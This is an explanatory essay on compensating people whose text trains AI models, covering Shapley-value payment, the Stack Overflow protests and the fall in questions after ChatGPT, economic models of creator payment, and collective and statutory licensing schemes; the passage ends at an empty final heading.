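If a platform paid people according to what their text adds, it would need a rule for text that overlaps. Suppose contributors A and B have written the same explanation, worth 60 to a developer, and C has written something different, worth 40. Together, the three contributions are worth 100. If each person receives their marginal value, A and B get nothing, because losing either copy would not reduce the total. C gets 40, and the other 60 goes unpaid.

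The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by averaging what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. Three people can join in six orders. A adds 60 in the three orders where A joins before B and nothing in the other three, for an average of 30. B's average is also 30. C adds 40 in every order. The payments are therefore 30, 30 and 40, which add up to the full 100.

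The rule divides a sum but does not determine how much the developer should pay. It can also reward copying. If B reposts the same explanation from a second account, that account counts as a separate person under the rule, and each of the three copies receives 20. B then collects 40 and A collects 20, although the developer gains nothing from the extra copy. A platform with pseudonymous accounts would have to detect such copies before it paid anyone.

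In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) use the Shapley value to divide the revenue from a model's output among the owners of its training data. They measure how likely a model trained on each combination of owners' data would be to generate that output. An owner whose data makes the output more likely receives a larger share. They tested the method on image generation, where it identified the most relevant sources of artworks.

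In principle, an exact calculation requires training a separate model on the text of every possible group of contributors. Three people can form seven groups, but 30 can form more than a billion, so nobody could do this for millions of Reddit users. A developer can estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which contributors could join, or train much smaller models and extrapolate. Even then, a single reply about a boiler would probably change a model less than random variation between training runs does.

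Treating a whole forum as one contributor would be more practical. The developer could estimate what the heating forum adds compared with the cooking forum, and the heating forum's members could decide how to divide or spend their share. This requires less calculation but leaves the members to argue about whose replies were useful. Upvotes would be an obvious measure, though people would have more reason to manipulate them once they were worth money.

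Payment also requires a record of where the text came from. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70% of which omitted licence information. Reddit knows which account wrote a comment, but a developer that got the same comment from an old public dataset may not. Jia and colleagues propose, but have not built or tested, a market that would track the source of each text, use small experiments to estimate its value before a sale, and divide the proceeds by a method like Shapley's.

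### Protests at Stack Overflow

In April 2023 Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, wrote that the company wanted to build models that "reward the users who contribute". In May 2024 the company announced that OpenAI would pay for access to the site's text. Some contributors responded by deleting their answers or replacing them with gibberish, and others changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI. On the site's discussion pages, the announcement of the partnership received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes.

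In *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) studied responses to that announcement and three others, including an earlier one about Google. They closely read 81 of the 328 posts, choosing ones by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, which are earned mainly through upvotes on contributions. Reactions were 99% negative in posts about compensation and 98% negative in posts about credit. One contributor complained, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free". Others cared less about money than about consent, and wanted a way to keep their own answers out of AI training.

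These percentages describe the people who took part in four discussions, and people who objected had more reason to comment than people who didn't mind. Scholtz and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not represent the whole site. They also cannot show that the AI deals caused people to leave, since many programmers had already started asking chatbots instead.

Deleting answers did little to stop AI developers from using them. Moderators reversed an unusually large number of edits after the OpenAI announcement, and the free data dumps still contained the original answers. The edits that survived mostly affected programmers looking for help on the site.

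An earlier protest had a more visible effect. A ban on AI-generated answers had strong support among users, and moderators went on strike from June to August 2023 after the company overruled it. They signed an open letter, with 125 signatures from moderators, and stopped closing unsuitable questions and handling complaints. Fewer questions were closed and complaints piled up. The dispute was about the site's quality, not licence fees, but it showed how much the company relied on unpaid work it could not quickly replace.

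### Strikes and collective bargaining

In a data strike, people put the same pressure on a technology company by withholding data from it. In *"Data Strikes"*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated such strikes against systems that recommend products or films and found that they could be effective. Forum contributors could stop answering questions until the platform agreed to share its licence fees. Unlike the Stack Overflow protesters, they would be withholding text that nobody had copied yet.

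In the example with three contributors, the developer loses nothing if A strikes alone. If A and B strike together, it loses 60, and they can demand a share of that. In a larger group, each person would be tempted to leave the strike to the others.

Jia and colleagues discuss several kinds of organisation that could negotiate for contributors. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and bargain over its use, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with health records. In a data trust, trustees manage data on people's behalf. Jia and colleagues favour data unions that form around a particular AI task. A developer building a repair assistant might negotiate with a union of heating engineers, electricians and mechanics, whose texts are more useful together than separately. Jia and colleagues concede that even a union may struggle to get a good price for text that is easy to replace.

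Forum users would also start with fewer legal advantages than *Le Monde*'s journalists. They are not Reddit's employees, so Reddit has no duty to bargain with them. In the United States, independent sellers who agree on a price can break antitrust law, which has an exemption for employees' unions.

### When payment lets AI replace more sales

A law requiring platforms to pay creators could also affect how much of the creators' work the platforms sell. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated alternatives, as the stock image company Shutterstock does. In the model, compensation makes creators better off but leads the platform to sell less of their work.

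Suppose two photographers, one better than the other, sell pictures through such a platform. It sets one price for their photos and another for AI images, which it makes with a model trained on their work. Customers' tastes differ, so a photo may not be exactly what a customer wants. The AI can match any taste, but its picture may be of lower quality. A photographer who earns too little to cover their costs leaves and takes their training data with them. The platform wants to keep both photographers because losing either would make the AI's pictures worse and harder to adjust.

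Under the first arrangement, the platform trains its AI on photographers' work without paying them. The weaker photographer can cover costs only by selling photos, so the platform keeps photo prices low enough for some customers to buy them. Under the second, photographers can refuse to supply training data, and those who agree share part of the revenue from AI images. The weaker photographer can now cover costs with that income alone, so the platform no longer needs to keep photo prices low. It raises them and sells more AI images.

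The table works through an example from Luo and colleagues, scaled to 1,000 customers and rounded to familiar prices. Each photographer receives 30% of the revenue from their own photos. If payment is required, the photographers also split 30% of the revenue from AI images equally.

| | No payment for training | Payment required |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a photo | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI image | $5.50 | $5.50 |
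| Customers who buy from the better photographer | 349 | 75 |
| Customers who buy from the weaker photographer | 49 | 0 |
| Customers who buy AI images | 602 | 925 |
| Better photographer's income | $368 | $904 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $52 | $763 |
| Platform's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' gain after paying | $621 | $28 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same in both columns, so the change comes only from the price of photos. The weaker photographer loses every sale but earns about fifteen times as much. Customers lose almost all their gain because photos become expensive and the platform charges as much for AI images as people will pay. Everyone's combined gain still rises by about 5%, since many customers now get pictures that suit them better. In this example the platform would not choose to pay, but it might if the photographers had higher costs and keeping them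 through photo sales became more expensive.

Mandatory payment widens the difference as the AI improves. Without mandatory payment, the platform charges more for AI images but leaves photo prices and sales unchanged. When payment is mandatory, the platform also raises photo prices, until nobody buys photos and both photographers earn money only from training data. Photo sales can recover if customers find the AI hard to direct.

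The way the platform divides the money can also affect who stays. An equal split can keep the weaker photographer on the platform even if their pictures barely improve the AI. If the platform pays according to how much each person's work improves the AI, the weaker photographer's share may no longer cover their costs. A Shapley-style division could have the same problem because it is designed to reflect each person's contribution, not what they need to keep working.

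Luo and colleagues name Reddit as a platform that requires users to grant training rights, but their model fits Reddit's users poorly in other ways. The engineer who posted the boiler reply has no sales to lose, and readers pay nothing for it. Reddit also licenses text to other companies, so it does not set the price of Google's AI answers or decide when Google shows them. Luo and colleagues also assume that creators who leave take their training data with them. They acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old work has less reason to protect creators' sales, even when it pays them nothing.

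On a forum, the closest equivalent to a sale is probably a reader. A platform with its own chatbot may have to keep showing contributors' replies to readers, because those who want an audience would otherwise stop posting. It could show the replies less often if it paid these contributors enough from the chatbot's revenue to make up for the lost audience, but few people would find $1.50 a year enough.

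## Whether communities keep writing

Stack Overflow's users asked 207,204 questions in March 2014, more than in any other month. In July 2026 they asked 1,442, a fall of 99.3%, according to figures from the site's public database that PPC Land (2026) reported. Licensing is now the company's second-largest business, even though its users have almost stopped asking questions.

| Period | New questions |
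|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI in May 2024, and questions fell by 73% between 2024 and 2025. The licensing money did not stop the decline. Licensing may still have had some effect, but nobody knows how many questions people would have asked without it.

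The database counts only questions that are still on the site, and older questions have had more time to be deleted. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 25,566 questions for December 2024 in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, but in August 2026 the database showed 17,938 for that month. If deletions explain the whole gap, about 30% of the month's questions are gone. If March 2014 lost the same proportion, users originally asked about 296,000 questions that month, and the true fall is 99.5%. Deletions therefore make the decline look slightly smaller than it was. The count also leaves out people who only read the site's 24 million old questions.

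### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates its effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming forums, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, and the early free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics.

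In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured the fall relative to the other sites, because a holiday or a general loss of interest in forums would have affected those sites too. They estimated a relative fall of 25% by the end of April 2023. The average over the whole period was 15%, because people took up ChatGPT gradually.

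The method assumes that Stack Overflow would have followed the other sites without ChatGPT. Posting on all five sites had followed similar trends during 2022, which supports the assumption. Some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT through private networks, so the true effect may be larger than 25%.

However, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would also include the effect of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow at that time. The site banned AI-written answers within a week of the release, which may have reduced posting. The evidence is also weaker for questions alone, which fell by an estimated 10%.

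Nobody can extend the comparison to the present. By mid-2023 Russian and Chinese programmers had other capable models, and AI was getting better at mathematics, so the four sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. The research is good evidence that ChatGPT caused a sudden drop in early 2023, but it does not show how much of the 99% fall AI caused.

### Hostile moderation

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and many users blamed the site's strict and sometimes unfriendly moderation. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as closure, no response or unexplained downvotes.

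Moderation may explain the slow decline in posting, but it does not explain the sudden drop very well. Posting fell as much in the six months after ChatGPT's release as in the previous three years, although users had been complaining about moderation all along. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell especially sharply, and posting generally fell more for languages with more public code on GitHub. This makes sense if people were switching to models trained on that code.

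The two explanations are compatible. In 2019 a beginner might have put up with a rude reply because there was nowhere better to ask. By 2023 a chatbot would answer the same question immediately and politely.

### Why Reddit's programmers kept posting

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that questions on Stack Overflow's most popular topics fell after ChatGPT's release, but posts in Reddit programming communities on the same topics did not detectably change. They compared posting in the months around the release with the same months a year earlier. They also estimated that Stack Overflow had lost about a million visitors a day, or 12% of its traffic.

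Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference between Reddit and Stack Overflow to Reddit's stronger social ties. A chatbot can fix a bug but is a poor replacement for people someone enjoys talking to. They infer this from the contrast between the sites, since the study did not measure how attached users were to one another. Reddit's communities also allow more open-ended discussion, so people who disliked Stack Overflow's rules had less reason to leave Reddit.

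The data end in March 2023, so later effects may differ. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which expert users became less active in some Reddit communities after ChatGPT's release, while newcomers posted more in factual communities.

Researchers also disagree about who left Stack Overflow. Burtch and colleagues found that questions increasingly came from older accounts, which suggests that newcomers were leaving. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to other forums, posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, compared with 22% for experienced users. The results may differ partly because the second study counted answers as well as questions. Losing experienced users reduces the supply of answers immediately, while the loss of newcomers matters later, when fewer of them have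 become experts.

### Questions that people no longer ask in public

People may write less on a forum because they no longer need to ask questions there, because they resent the sale of their work, or because they have lost their audience, and each problem needs a different remedy.

The strongest evidence is that readers are asking fewer questions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions declined mainly on topics that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily, where a model would have had plenty of text to learn from.

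These are shares of a much smaller total. If Python is typical of the whole site, users asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and fewer than 1,800 in December 2025. People have therefore taken most of their hard questions elsewhere too. Those questions have probably not all moved to GitHub, since *Coding Alone?*, a study of programmers there, found that how much people produce is less closely linked than before to how much they take part in public discussion.

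A remedy would have to make some of these private exchanges public. Some of Pang and colleagues' interviewees suggested that AI could help users privately and then share checked answers with the community. Users would have to consent, and someone would have to check the answers.

### Resentment and lost readers

The best evidence on resentment comes from photography. In 2020 the stock image site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 pictures for AI research, and the photographers could not opt out. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert et al., 2024) found that photographers whose work was included then uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month. Professionals reacted most strongly. The photographers did not cut back in the same way on Instagram, so they probably had not just lost interest in taking pictures.

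Unsplash gave the pictures away, so the study measured reactions to AI use, not to a sale. Professional photographers also have income to protect, unlike an engineer who answers questions about boilers. On Stack Overflow, resentment of the OpenAI deal cannot explain most of the decline, because questions had already fallen by 41% in 2023. Resentment could still do damage by driving away a few prolific experts. Kim and colleagues classified only 2.2% of users as mainly answering questions. To keep contributors who object, a platform could ask for their consent, credit them properly or give them a share of the money.

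Experts may also stop because fewer people see their work. Experienced users reduced their answers more than their questions, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answers earned less recognition once fewer programmers were visiting. Kim and colleagues found that people who mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers after ChatGPT's release but asked as many questions as before. Neither result proves that experts lost motivation, since they also had fewer questions to answer. If experts are stopping because they lost their audience, AI developers could bring them readers by naming them and linking to their posts.

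### What a payment to the platform can do

A licence fee does not obtain the writer's consent, bring the writer a reader, or give anyone a reason to ask a question in public. The platform might spend the money on things that do, such as better moderation or tools that match questions with experts, but the payment does not ensure this.

A licensing fee can at least keep the site open. Gans (2024) points out in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* that a platform funded by advertising might lose too much revenue to cover its fixed costs. AI developers might then have to support it to keep new text coming.

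Banning AI-written answers may also help communities keep writing. Eighteen Stack Exchange communities had done so by April 2023. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared them with similar communities without a ban. Questions rose by 13% on average, though the share that received an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. Both effects appeared only outside science and technology. Questions rose where AI was less reliable and people valued social contact, so a ban might help a parenting forum more than a Python forum.

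A platform could test whether licensing money itself helps keep communities writing by giving a share of it to randomly chosen communities and comparing their members' posts with those of other communities over the following year. It would need to measure quality as well as quantity, because payment could attract a lot of poor text.

### Paying the writers

In the research that Pang and colleagues review, people's reasons for writing without pay include reputation, enjoyment, a sense of belonging and the expectation that others will help in return. The research also suggests that fairness and mutual obligation do more than material rewards to keep people contributing. A very small payment could therefore be worse than none if it made a favour feel like badly paid work. An engineer who would happily spend twenty minutes helping a stranger is unlikely to do it for the cent or so per post that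 Reddit could pay.

Gans models this choice for a contributor who sees a question and can either answer it or leave it to the next person. The contributor values having the question answered at B, whoever does it, and gets an extra satisfaction u from answering it personally. The next person will answer with probability q, and each delay multiplies the value by δ, a number below 1. The contributor answers if

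B + u − cost ≥ δqB / (1 − δ(1 − q))

The left side is the gain from answering now, and the right side is the expected gain from waiting for someone else to answer. When AI answers the easy questions, the next person is less likely to answer any given question that remains. Waiting becomes less attractive, so contributors take on harder questions than before.

Suppose B is 100, u is 20, δ is 0.9 and the effort of answering is spread evenly between 40 and 140. Without AI, people write answers that take 58 or less. If AI handles everything that takes up to 50, people write answers that take between 50 and 64. Developers then get some difficult answers, those between 58 and 64, that nobody would have written without AI. But the chance that any one contributor answers falls from 18% to 14%, so people write less in total.

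Gans concludes that AI is unlikely to run out of useful training data in this way. The rising share of advanced questions on Stack Overflow fits his model, but the large fall in their number does not fit his optimistic conclusion. The model also keeps u fixed, though Gans acknowledges that u could fall if people dislike giving free training data to commercial developers.

A developer might pay for each answer. Payment would make each contributor more willing to answer, but it would also give them more reason to wait for someone else to do it, since others would be more willing too. The developer therefore gets less for its money than it would if people decided without considering whether others would answer, and it might decline to pay for some answers that are worth more than the effort of writing them.

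### When writers rely on AI

Dai and colleagues are more pessimistic in the long-run version of their model. It divides writers into original ones, who draw on their own expertise, and rank-and-file ones, who rely on AI tools. As the AI improves, rank-and-file writers use it more and repeat more of its errors. Their texts become more alike, so each new text adds less to the next AI's training. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision" because a more precise AI makes its future training text less useful.

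They measure the model's quality by its precision, K, which depends approximately on the accumulated stocks of original text, S_O, and AI-assisted text, S_C:

K = S_O + S_C / (1 + (σ² + λK) β² S_C)

Here β measures how strongly shared errors affect rank-and-file writers, σ² is the size of those errors without AI, and λ is how much a better model adds to them. K also appears on the right-hand side because a better model makes new AI-assisted text more uniform.

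Suppose σ² and β are both 1 and there is no original text. If AI has no influence on writers (λ = 0), an unlimited supply of rank-and-file text raises precision to 1. If λ is 2, the same supply raises it only to 0.5. With λ still at 2, adding three units of original text brings precision to about 3.14, of which the unlimited rank-and-file text contributes only 0.14.

The developer should therefore want to pay original writers well, but in the model it cannot tell the two groups apart when it buys in bulk, so it pays everyone the same rate. If one writer in ten is original and the other nine add almost nothing, the developer breaks even by paying each writer a tenth of what original work is worth. Original writers who can earn more elsewhere may leave. If they all do, precision in the example cannot rise above 0.5, however much the remaining writers produce.

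Here the developer keeps buying new text from people, but those people have become too dependent on AI. This differs from "model collapse", in which a model deteriorates because developers train it on AI output.

Dai and colleagues offer no data showing that this is happening, and their result depends on some strong assumptions. They acknowledge that original writers would stay if the developer could pay them a higher rate, and on a real forum, votes and past posts give the developer some idea of who those writers are. The model also assumes that the developer cares only about immediate profit, but a real one might pay more now to keep good writers. Like the short-run version, the model fits paid writers better than volunteers.

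Some evidence supports the claim that AI makes people's writing more alike. Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer a random sample of Stack Overflow questions and compared its answers with users' answers. After ChatGPT's release, people who had mainly asked questions began to post more answers, and their answers became more similar to the AI's. But the share of their answers that askers accepted fell, while askers accepted more of the answers from established experts. The community could still recognise useful work, and its choices might help a developer decide what to train on. The study covers only one year after the release and has no comparison site.

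The evidence would be stronger if different people's answers were growing more alike, and fastest on topics where AI is most capable. Researchers would then need to show that the newer text is worse for training. They could train otherwise identical models on equal amounts of forum text from before and after ChatGPT's release, and test them on problems that have not changed, such as why a boiler loses pressure. If the newer text worked just as well, this step in the argument for the curse of precision would fail, even if forums had far fewer posts.

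## Collective and statutory licences, and their effect on smaller developers

Few platforms are large enough to negotiate with Google or OpenAI, and few developers can afford what Reddit charges. Publishers, lawyers and governments have suggested four replacements for one-to-one deals: prices that websites post for crawlers to read, voluntary collecting societies, collective licences that also cover non-members, and statutory licences with a fixed royalty.

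### Prices posted on websites

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that lets a site add payment terms to its robots.txt file, which can otherwise only allow or block crawlers. For example, a site can ask for a fee each time a crawler loads a page, or a royalty each time a model uses the page in an answer. RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) lists Reddit, Quora and Medium among the first supporters. The nonprofit RSL Collective published the finished specification in December 2025 and reported that more than 1,500 organisations endorsed it (RSL Collective, 2025).

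A crawler can ignore a price posted in robots.txt, just as it can ignore any other instruction there. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for millions of sites, can enforce a price because the crawler's requests pass through its network. In July 2025 it began testing a service called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the site's price and a standard web code meaning "payment required". The crawler can then either repeat the request with an agreement to pay or go without the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site.

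A charge per crawl earns a forum little from training. If a heating forum has 100,000 threads and charges a tenth of a cent for each, a developer can copy them all for $100 and train on them for years. A royalty per answer would provide continuing payments, but only the developer would have the records needed to calculate it.

The RSL Collective, which is renaming itself the Internet Licensing Collective, also sells a single licence to all its members' sites. Yahoo became its first licensee in November 2026, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). Yahoo pays a fee that rises with revenue, and publishers receive money according to how Scout, Yahoo's AI search engine, uses their content. Neither side has disclosed the amount.

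No major AI company had committed to the RSL standard by October 2025, according to CJR. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had not bought the collective licence before November 2026 either, since Yahoo was the first licensee. Yahoo helped to launch RSL, so its purchase is weak evidence that developers who had no part in designing the terms will accept them.

Under both RSL and pay per crawl, the money goes to whoever runs the site. The owner of a small heating forum could earn something without hiring a lawyer, but does not have to share it with the people who answer questions there. Membership in the collective is non-exclusive, as Digiday reported, so Reddit can use it for small customers and keep its private contracts with large ones.

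### Voluntary collecting societies

Radio stations buy one licence from a society that songwriters have joined, instead of asking each songwriter for permission to play a song. The society deducts its costs and divides the rest of the money among its members.

In 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced a similar licence for AI training. It was meant for owners who are "not in a position to negotiate direct licensing agreements", according to News Sniffer's *Collective licence to ensure UK authors get paid*. In a survey by the writers' society ALCS, 81% of respondents wanted to take part if individual licensing was not viable. The equivalent society for publishers is free to join, keeps a little over 5% of the money it handles and lets members make their own deals, as Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* explains.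 Such licences are still rare in the EU, where the Swedish songwriters' society STIM offers one, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*.

A voluntary society collects only for its members, so unclaimed money is a small problem. It arises mainly when the society cannot trace someone it owes. In the EU, a society generally has to keep such money available for three years, after which its members decide what to do with it.

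The heating engineer would struggle to join ALCS because it pays for books and for articles in publications with a standard serial number, not for Reddit replies. Even a society that accepted forum posts would have little to sell, because developers can license the same text from Reddit.

### Collective licences that cover non-members

An extended collective licence also covers copyright owners who never joined the society that grants it. If the society represents enough owners of a certain kind of work, the law lets it license all work of that kind, except where an owner opts out. Nordic countries have long used this system for broadcasting and photocopying. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive permits such licences if the society treats non-members equally and lets them opt out at any time.

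Spain proposed such a licence for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew the plan in January 2025 after creators objected. The idea also fits awkwardly with the EU's opt-out from text mining, under which a developer needs a licence only for works whose owners have opted out. The society could therefore license only the works of people who had already refused, and they would have to opt out again to stay out of its licence. A Wolters Kluwer blog calls this "an incoherent double-opt-out system". It also points out that a licence to copy works for training may not protect a developer whose model later repeats them word for word.

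Unclaimed money matters much more here because the society collects for people who may not know it exists. After some years, the society typically spends unclaimed money on its members or on cultural projects, so novelists could end up with money collected for forum posts.

Forum users also have no collecting society to represent them. A group of book authors could hardly claim to represent people who post advice on forums, and a society of forum writers would need a large membership before it could legally license posts by non-members.

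### Statutory licences

With a statutory licence, the law itself gives developers permission, and a public authority sets what they pay. Owners usually cannot refuse.

In December 2025 a committee of India's trade department proposed a mandatory licence covering any work a developer can lawfully access. Once developers began selling their AI, they would owe a percentage of their worldwide revenue from it, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. One nonprofit body would collect the money and distribute it through societies for each kind of work. Owners could not withhold their work from training, though people outside the societies could register to claim a share.

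*AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a presentation for the nonprofit Creative Commons, lists the Indian case ANI Media v. OpenAI as one in which training counted as fair dealing, roughly India's version of fair use. If that position holds, Indian copyright owners currently have no right to payment for training. A mandatory licence would then give them income they could not win in court, and developers would have less reason to support the licence.

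*The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study written for the European Parliament, compared several legal regimes and recommended a statutory licence with a royalty set by an authority. Parliament adopted a different recommendation. The study's comparison covered how much new work people would create, what opting in or out would cost them, and the cost of running a licensing system.

But in its resolution of 10 March 2026, the Parliament asked the European Commission to encourage voluntary collective licences. It also wanted developers to disclose fully what they train on, and courts to presume infringement when developers don't. The resolution is not law, but Wolters Kluwer expects statutory licensing to come up when the Commission reviews the Copyright Directive.

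The United States is further from a compulsory scheme. Jurcys and Fenwick report that in March 2026 the White House recommended leaving fair use to the courts and suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing.

Some proposals combine a compulsory payment with a right to refuse. Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, would let owners opt out and charge AI providers a levy for everyone else's works. This would suit a contributor who objects to AI training at any price, if the opt-out worked for a single comment as well as for a whole site.

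Licence fees often go to publishers and record labels that have bought the rights, so authors may see little of them, according to a University of Amsterdam paper described in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026). Community text is unusual because the writer normally keeps the copyright. If a statutory royalty goes to the copyright owner, the writer of a Reddit post has a better claim to it than Reddit does. Reddit could then change its terms to make users sign the royalty over to it, unless the law prevented this.

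Very few forum users would register their posts, so almost all the money due to forum users would go unclaimed. The rule for unclaimed money would therefore determine who benefits from community text. A legislature could direct this money to grants for the communities that wrote the text, but if the law doesn't specify a use, the money will probably go to better organised groups.

| Scheme | Who sets the price | Who gets the money | Unclaimed money | Can owners refuse? | Would a forum user get anything? |
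|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted web terms | Each site, or the collective by negotiation | Site owners | Little, since the payee is the site | Yes, but the site decides | Only if the platform chose to share |
| Voluntary society | The society, by negotiation | Members | Members decide after a search for the owner | Yes, by not joining | Unlikely, as few could join |
| Extended collective licence | The society, by negotiation | Members, and non-members who claim | Often members or cultural projects | Yes, by opting out | Only if a society represented forum writers |
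| Statutory licence | A public authority | Registered owners | Depends on the law | Usually not | Has a legal claim, but rarely one worth pursuing |

### Sag's argument about scale

*The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (Sag, 2025) argues that no licensing system could supply what large models need. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to publish that much text, and the result would still lack the variety a general-purpose model needs. Most of the text on the web belongs to people who have never managed their rights. Each person's text adds almost nothing to a model, so finding and paying that person costs more than the text is worth.

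Platforms like Reddit are the best counterexample, because one contract covers the work of millions of people. If Reddit's 17 billion posts and comments average 50 tokens each, they total 0.85 trillion tokens. That is nearly 6% of what Meta used for Llama 3, so a developer would need about eighteen platforms of that size to match it. Sag accepts that platforms can grant such licences, but replies that few such platforms exist apart from those the largest technology companies already own.

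Sag also doubts that a collecting society could divide the money. ASCAP, an American society for songwriters, has data on which songs get played. To save on costs, it pays nothing to members who have earned less than $1 for a direct deposit or $100 for a cheque. A society for language models would have no such data, since nobody can reliably trace an answer to the texts that shaped it. Sag thinks it could do no better than split the money equally among everyone whose writing was in the training data. If it collected $5 billion a year for two billion writers, each would be due $2.50, and confirming each writer's identity could easily cost more than that. Only large owners would get paid, and in Sag's view the scheme would work more like a tax than a licence.

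This argument is much stronger for training than for retrieval. When a chatbot looks up a thread about boilers, its developer can record which thread it used, and a collecting society could base payments on those records, as the Internet Licensing Collective plans to do with Yahoo. Sag agrees that retrieval strengthens the case for a licence, because the chatbot may quote or closely paraphrase the page. Even for training, a society could use a Shapley-style division to pay whole communities instead of individual writers.

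A statutory licence would also remove one of the obstacles Sag describes, since developers would not have to find anyone to ask for permission. They would pay into a fund, and its administrators would still have to decide who receives the money.

### Samuelson's assessment and the replies

The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson examined collective licensing for AI training in a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to *At the boundary*, the journal's summary (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), she considers statutory payments and levies on commercial models, and finds that the transaction costs are prohibitive and that harder economic and moral questions remain. Large publishers may be able to negotiate training licences, but individual authors face such high costs that collective licensing would not work for them without some form of intervention.

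Stephens supports licensing but, in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, lists objections that Samuelson had raised earlier. Billions of people might have a claim, and administrators could take most of the money. Many works have no traceable owner. Countries would set different rules, and some might charge nothing, which would help developers based there. New companies would have to pay for text that established ones had already copied for free.

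Supporters answer some of these points from experience with books, journals and music. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, describe collecting societies as "uniquely equipped" to help owners earn money from their rights. The paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences and so has an interest in the conclusion. The 5% that the British publishers' society deducts shows that administration need not use up most of the money, at least when owners have registered and their payments are reasonably large. It is weak evidence of what it would cost to send $2.50 to someone known only by a username.

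Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, makes the narrower claim that developers can license professionally published works, and treats amateur writing on the web as a separate matter. This is compatible with much of what Samuelson and Sag argue. A collecting society could plausibly license textbooks on heating but have no workable way to license heating engineers' advice on Reddit. In that case, collective licensing would raise publishers' income but leave the market for community text much as it is, with platforms selling access and contributors getting nothing.

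### An intermediary that bargains for creators

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would negotiate with the developer on behalf of all creators, giving them more power than they would have bargaining alone, and would pay each creator in a way that encourages the right amount of work.

In the earlier example of an original creator, the ideal effort was one unit, which added 1 to the developer's revenue and cost 0.5. When the developer set the price, it gained 0.25 and the creator gained 0.125 after costs.

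Suppose the intermediary offers the creator 1 per unit of effort, minus a fixed charge of 0.25. Each extra bit of work now earns its full value, so the creator does the whole unit, receives 0.75 and keeps 0.25 after costs. The developer pays the intermediary 0.75 for work worth 1 and also keeps 0.25. The creator is twice as well off and the developer loses nothing. A higher fixed charge would shift some of the gain to the developer without changing how hard the creator works.

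With many creators, the intermediary would pay each one according to their contribution to the total gain, using a method related to the Shapley value. Original creators would do best, because less of their work duplicates other people's.

All of this assumes full information. The intermediary must know how much effort each person made, how original the result was and what it is worth to the developer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and present the design as a benchmark for later proposals, not as a finished policy. On a forum, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a confident reply came from an experienced person or a chatbot.

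Dai and colleagues also assume that the intermediary acts faithfully for the creators. Reddit already acts as an intermediary by bargaining for millions of writers at once, but it keeps the fee. An intermediary that contributors could vote out or leave would have more reason to pay them. The paper's model also has only one developer, so it cannot show whether a strong intermediary would make it harder for new developers to enter the market.

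### What a flat fee means for a new developer

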